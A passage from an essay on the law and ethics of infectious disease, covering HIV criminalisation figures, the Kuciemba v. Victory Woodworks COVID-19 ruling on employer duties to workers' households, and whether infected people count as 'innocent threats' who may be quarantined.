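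HIV prosecutions are becoming more common again. *New data presented at AIDS 2026 reveal renewed rise in HIV criminalisation* (2026), from the HIV Justice Network, which campaigns against such prosecutions, counts 150 cases reported worldwide between 1 June 2025 and 15 June 2026. In *Science, Rights, and HIV on Trial*, Bernard, Várguez Villanueva and colleagues (2026) report that the 93 cases documented by the middle of 2026 already exceeded the full-year totals for 2023 and 2024. These figures are rough. According to the notes to the network's *Cases* database, its staff count a case from the first media report, even if it never reaches a court, and many others probably go unreported. The network's *2025 in review* attributes that year's rise largely to more enforcement and reporting in a few countries.

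Bernard and colleagues also point out that many of the accused did things that carried little or no risk of transmitting HIV. Someone whose treatment keeps the virus at undetectable levels doesn't transmit it through sex. If he doesn't tell his partner he has HIV, she may feel deceived, but he hasn't endangered her, and the case for punishing Doug or Dica depends on the danger.

The charges in one Georgia case ranged from murder to reckless conduct. Prosecutors accused a man of having sex with his wife without telling her that he had HIV, which doctors had diagnosed as early as 2006. In 2022 she learned that she was infected, and she died days later. According to WSB-TV's *Man accused of giving HIV to his wife without telling her* (2026), prosecutors dropped two murder charges in October 2026 and he pleaded guilty to reckless conduct towards her and two other women. The warrant based that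 charge on his silence about the diagnosis, so it didn't depend on who had infected whom or why his wife died.

### Suing over COVID-19

Simana argued in 2020 that people who knew, or should have known, that they had COVID-19 and still went out should have to compensate those they infected. A claimant has to prove that the other person owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, that the breach caused her illness and that she suffered a loss. American courts had long accepted such claims for other diseases. In a 2006 case about HIV, Californian judges extended the duty to people who had "reason to know" they were infected, so Nell could be liable in a civil court for a risk she never noticed. Simana expected the hardest part to be proving who had infected whom.

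The most important Californian case concerned an employer, Victory Woodworks. Robert Kuciemba and his wife, Corby, alleged that in the summer of 2020 the company moved workers who might have been exposed to the virus to a building site in San Francisco, without taking the precautions that the local health officer had ordered. They said that Robert caught the virus while working alongside those workers and passed it to Corby, who spent several weeks in hospital and at one point was breathing with the help of a machine. The judges had to assume these allegations were true when deciding whether she could sue.

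Victory argued that workers' compensation was the only remedy because Corby had caught the virus from her husband, Robert, who was infected at work. The California Supreme Court disagreed because Robert had traded away only his own right to sue. But it unanimously held that employers owe workers' households no duty to prevent the spread of COVID-19.

The judges accepted much of the case for a duty. Anyone could foresee that an infected worker would go home and infect his family, and employers knew more about outbreaks and had more control over the workplace than the families did. The judges also found that moral blame counted in Corby's favour. But the number of possible lawsuits decided the case. In 2016 the same court had let families sue over asbestos that workers carried home on their clothes, but few companies had used asbestos and the cancer it causes is rare. COVID-19 can spread in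 15 minutes, so every employer in California was a potential defendant and millions of people were potential claimants.

Each case would also have been slow and expensive, because a worker might have caught the virus on the bus, at the grocery shop or from a colleague who ignored the rules. The judges feared that employers would close or slow down essential work, since even perfect precautions can't eliminate infection. They added that the balance might change in the future.

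The argument is uncomfortable because it makes a person's claim weaker as more people have the same complaint. The judges never suggested that Victory had treated Corby properly, and she may well have been wronged without having a right to sue. The decision is better understood as a judgment that lawsuits are a bad way to pay for an epidemic. That would be easier to accept if some other scheme had covered her, as workers' compensation covered Robert. The ruling doesn't protect someone like Kate, because the judges confined it to employers and the households of their workers.

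### Why prosecutors rarely act

A criminal court needs stronger proof than a civil one, and it is much easier to prove who passed on HIV than who passed on flu. One of the women in Dica's case had had only one other sexual partner in 18 years, her husband. One of Konzani's partners had two later boyfriends, who both tested negative. Few people with flu could list everyone they had shared air with in the week before their fever. Even the Austrian prosecutors, who had a nearly perfect genetic match, failed to prove a homicide.

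An offence like Dixon's public nuisance avoids that problem, as the Austrian endangerment charge did, but it creates a very large number of suspects. In January 2021, about a million people in England had the virus at once. If a tenth of them had gone out suspecting they were infected, the police would have had 100,000 offenders to find. Spelman's worry about whom the police would pick applies here too, and the HIV Justice Network reports that HIV prosecutions already fall disproportionately on marginalised groups.

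The worry about testing is also more serious in an epidemic. A person with COVID-19 is contagious for only a few days, so a test is useful only if it comes quickly, and people with mild symptoms have little medical reason to take one. If a positive result mainly exposes them to prosecution, some will choose not to test. Legislators could remove that incentive by punishing people who ought to have known they were infected, but this would make criminals of Nell and many tired parents.

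### Restrictions that need no fault

Health officers can avoid most of these difficulties because they don't have to blame anyone. They can isolate a person like Carl as an **innocent threat**, the philosophers' term for someone who endangers others without being morally responsible for the danger. In a typical example, a villain throws a man off a ledge, and the man is about to land on somebody. Carl isn't quite as innocent as the falling man, since he walked into the bar himself, but he didn't know he was dangerous.

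It may seem unfair to burden Carl when he is no more to blame than the people he might infect. One could say that whoever can prevent the infection most easily should do so, whether carrier or potential victim. On that view, if one customer with a weak immune system could protect herself with a good mask, she might have to wear it, and Carl could stay.

The alternative is that people have a special responsibility for the dangers their own bodies create, even when they can't help creating them. Suppose a man thrashes in his sleep and injures whoever is in the next bunk. He isn't to blame, but if the hostel has one single room, he should move into it, even if moving is slightly more trouble for him than for the others. This seems right, and it explains why quarantine applies to the infected rather than the vulnerable. It also answers the complaint that carriers are being made to serve other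 people's health, because, as Frowe says of staying at home, they are only being kept from making others worse off.

There are limits to what an innocent threat must bear. A driver whose brakes fail without warning should steer into a hedge and wreck his car rather than hit a pedestrian, but few people would require him to drive off a cliff. Most people can likewise be expected to stay at home for a week when infected, but the loss may be much worse for someone who will lose his job or has nobody to bring him food. Since he has done nothing to deserve that loss, there is a strong case for the public to cover it. The English health reformer John Simon proposed this in the principles that the 1886 article reprinted. Anyone too poor to take the necessary precautions should receive help "liberally out of common stock", while anyone who *chose* not to take them should face a penalty and pay for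 the harm.

Mask rules are harder to justify in this way, because most of the people they cover aren't threats. Spelman's answer is that the police can't tell who is infected, but this works only if the rule burdens everyone else only slightly. In January 2021 a mask rule would have burdened about 52 harmless people in England for each dangerous one. When only one person in 1,000 is infected, it burdens 999 harmless people for each dangerous one, and the argument is much weaker. It is weaker still for a lockdown, which burdens each person far more than a mask does.

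Fault becomes relevant again once a carrier knows he is infected. If Carl tests positive, is ordered to stay at home and goes back to the bar anyway, he knows what Kate knew, and a fine for breaking the order would be a deserved punishment.
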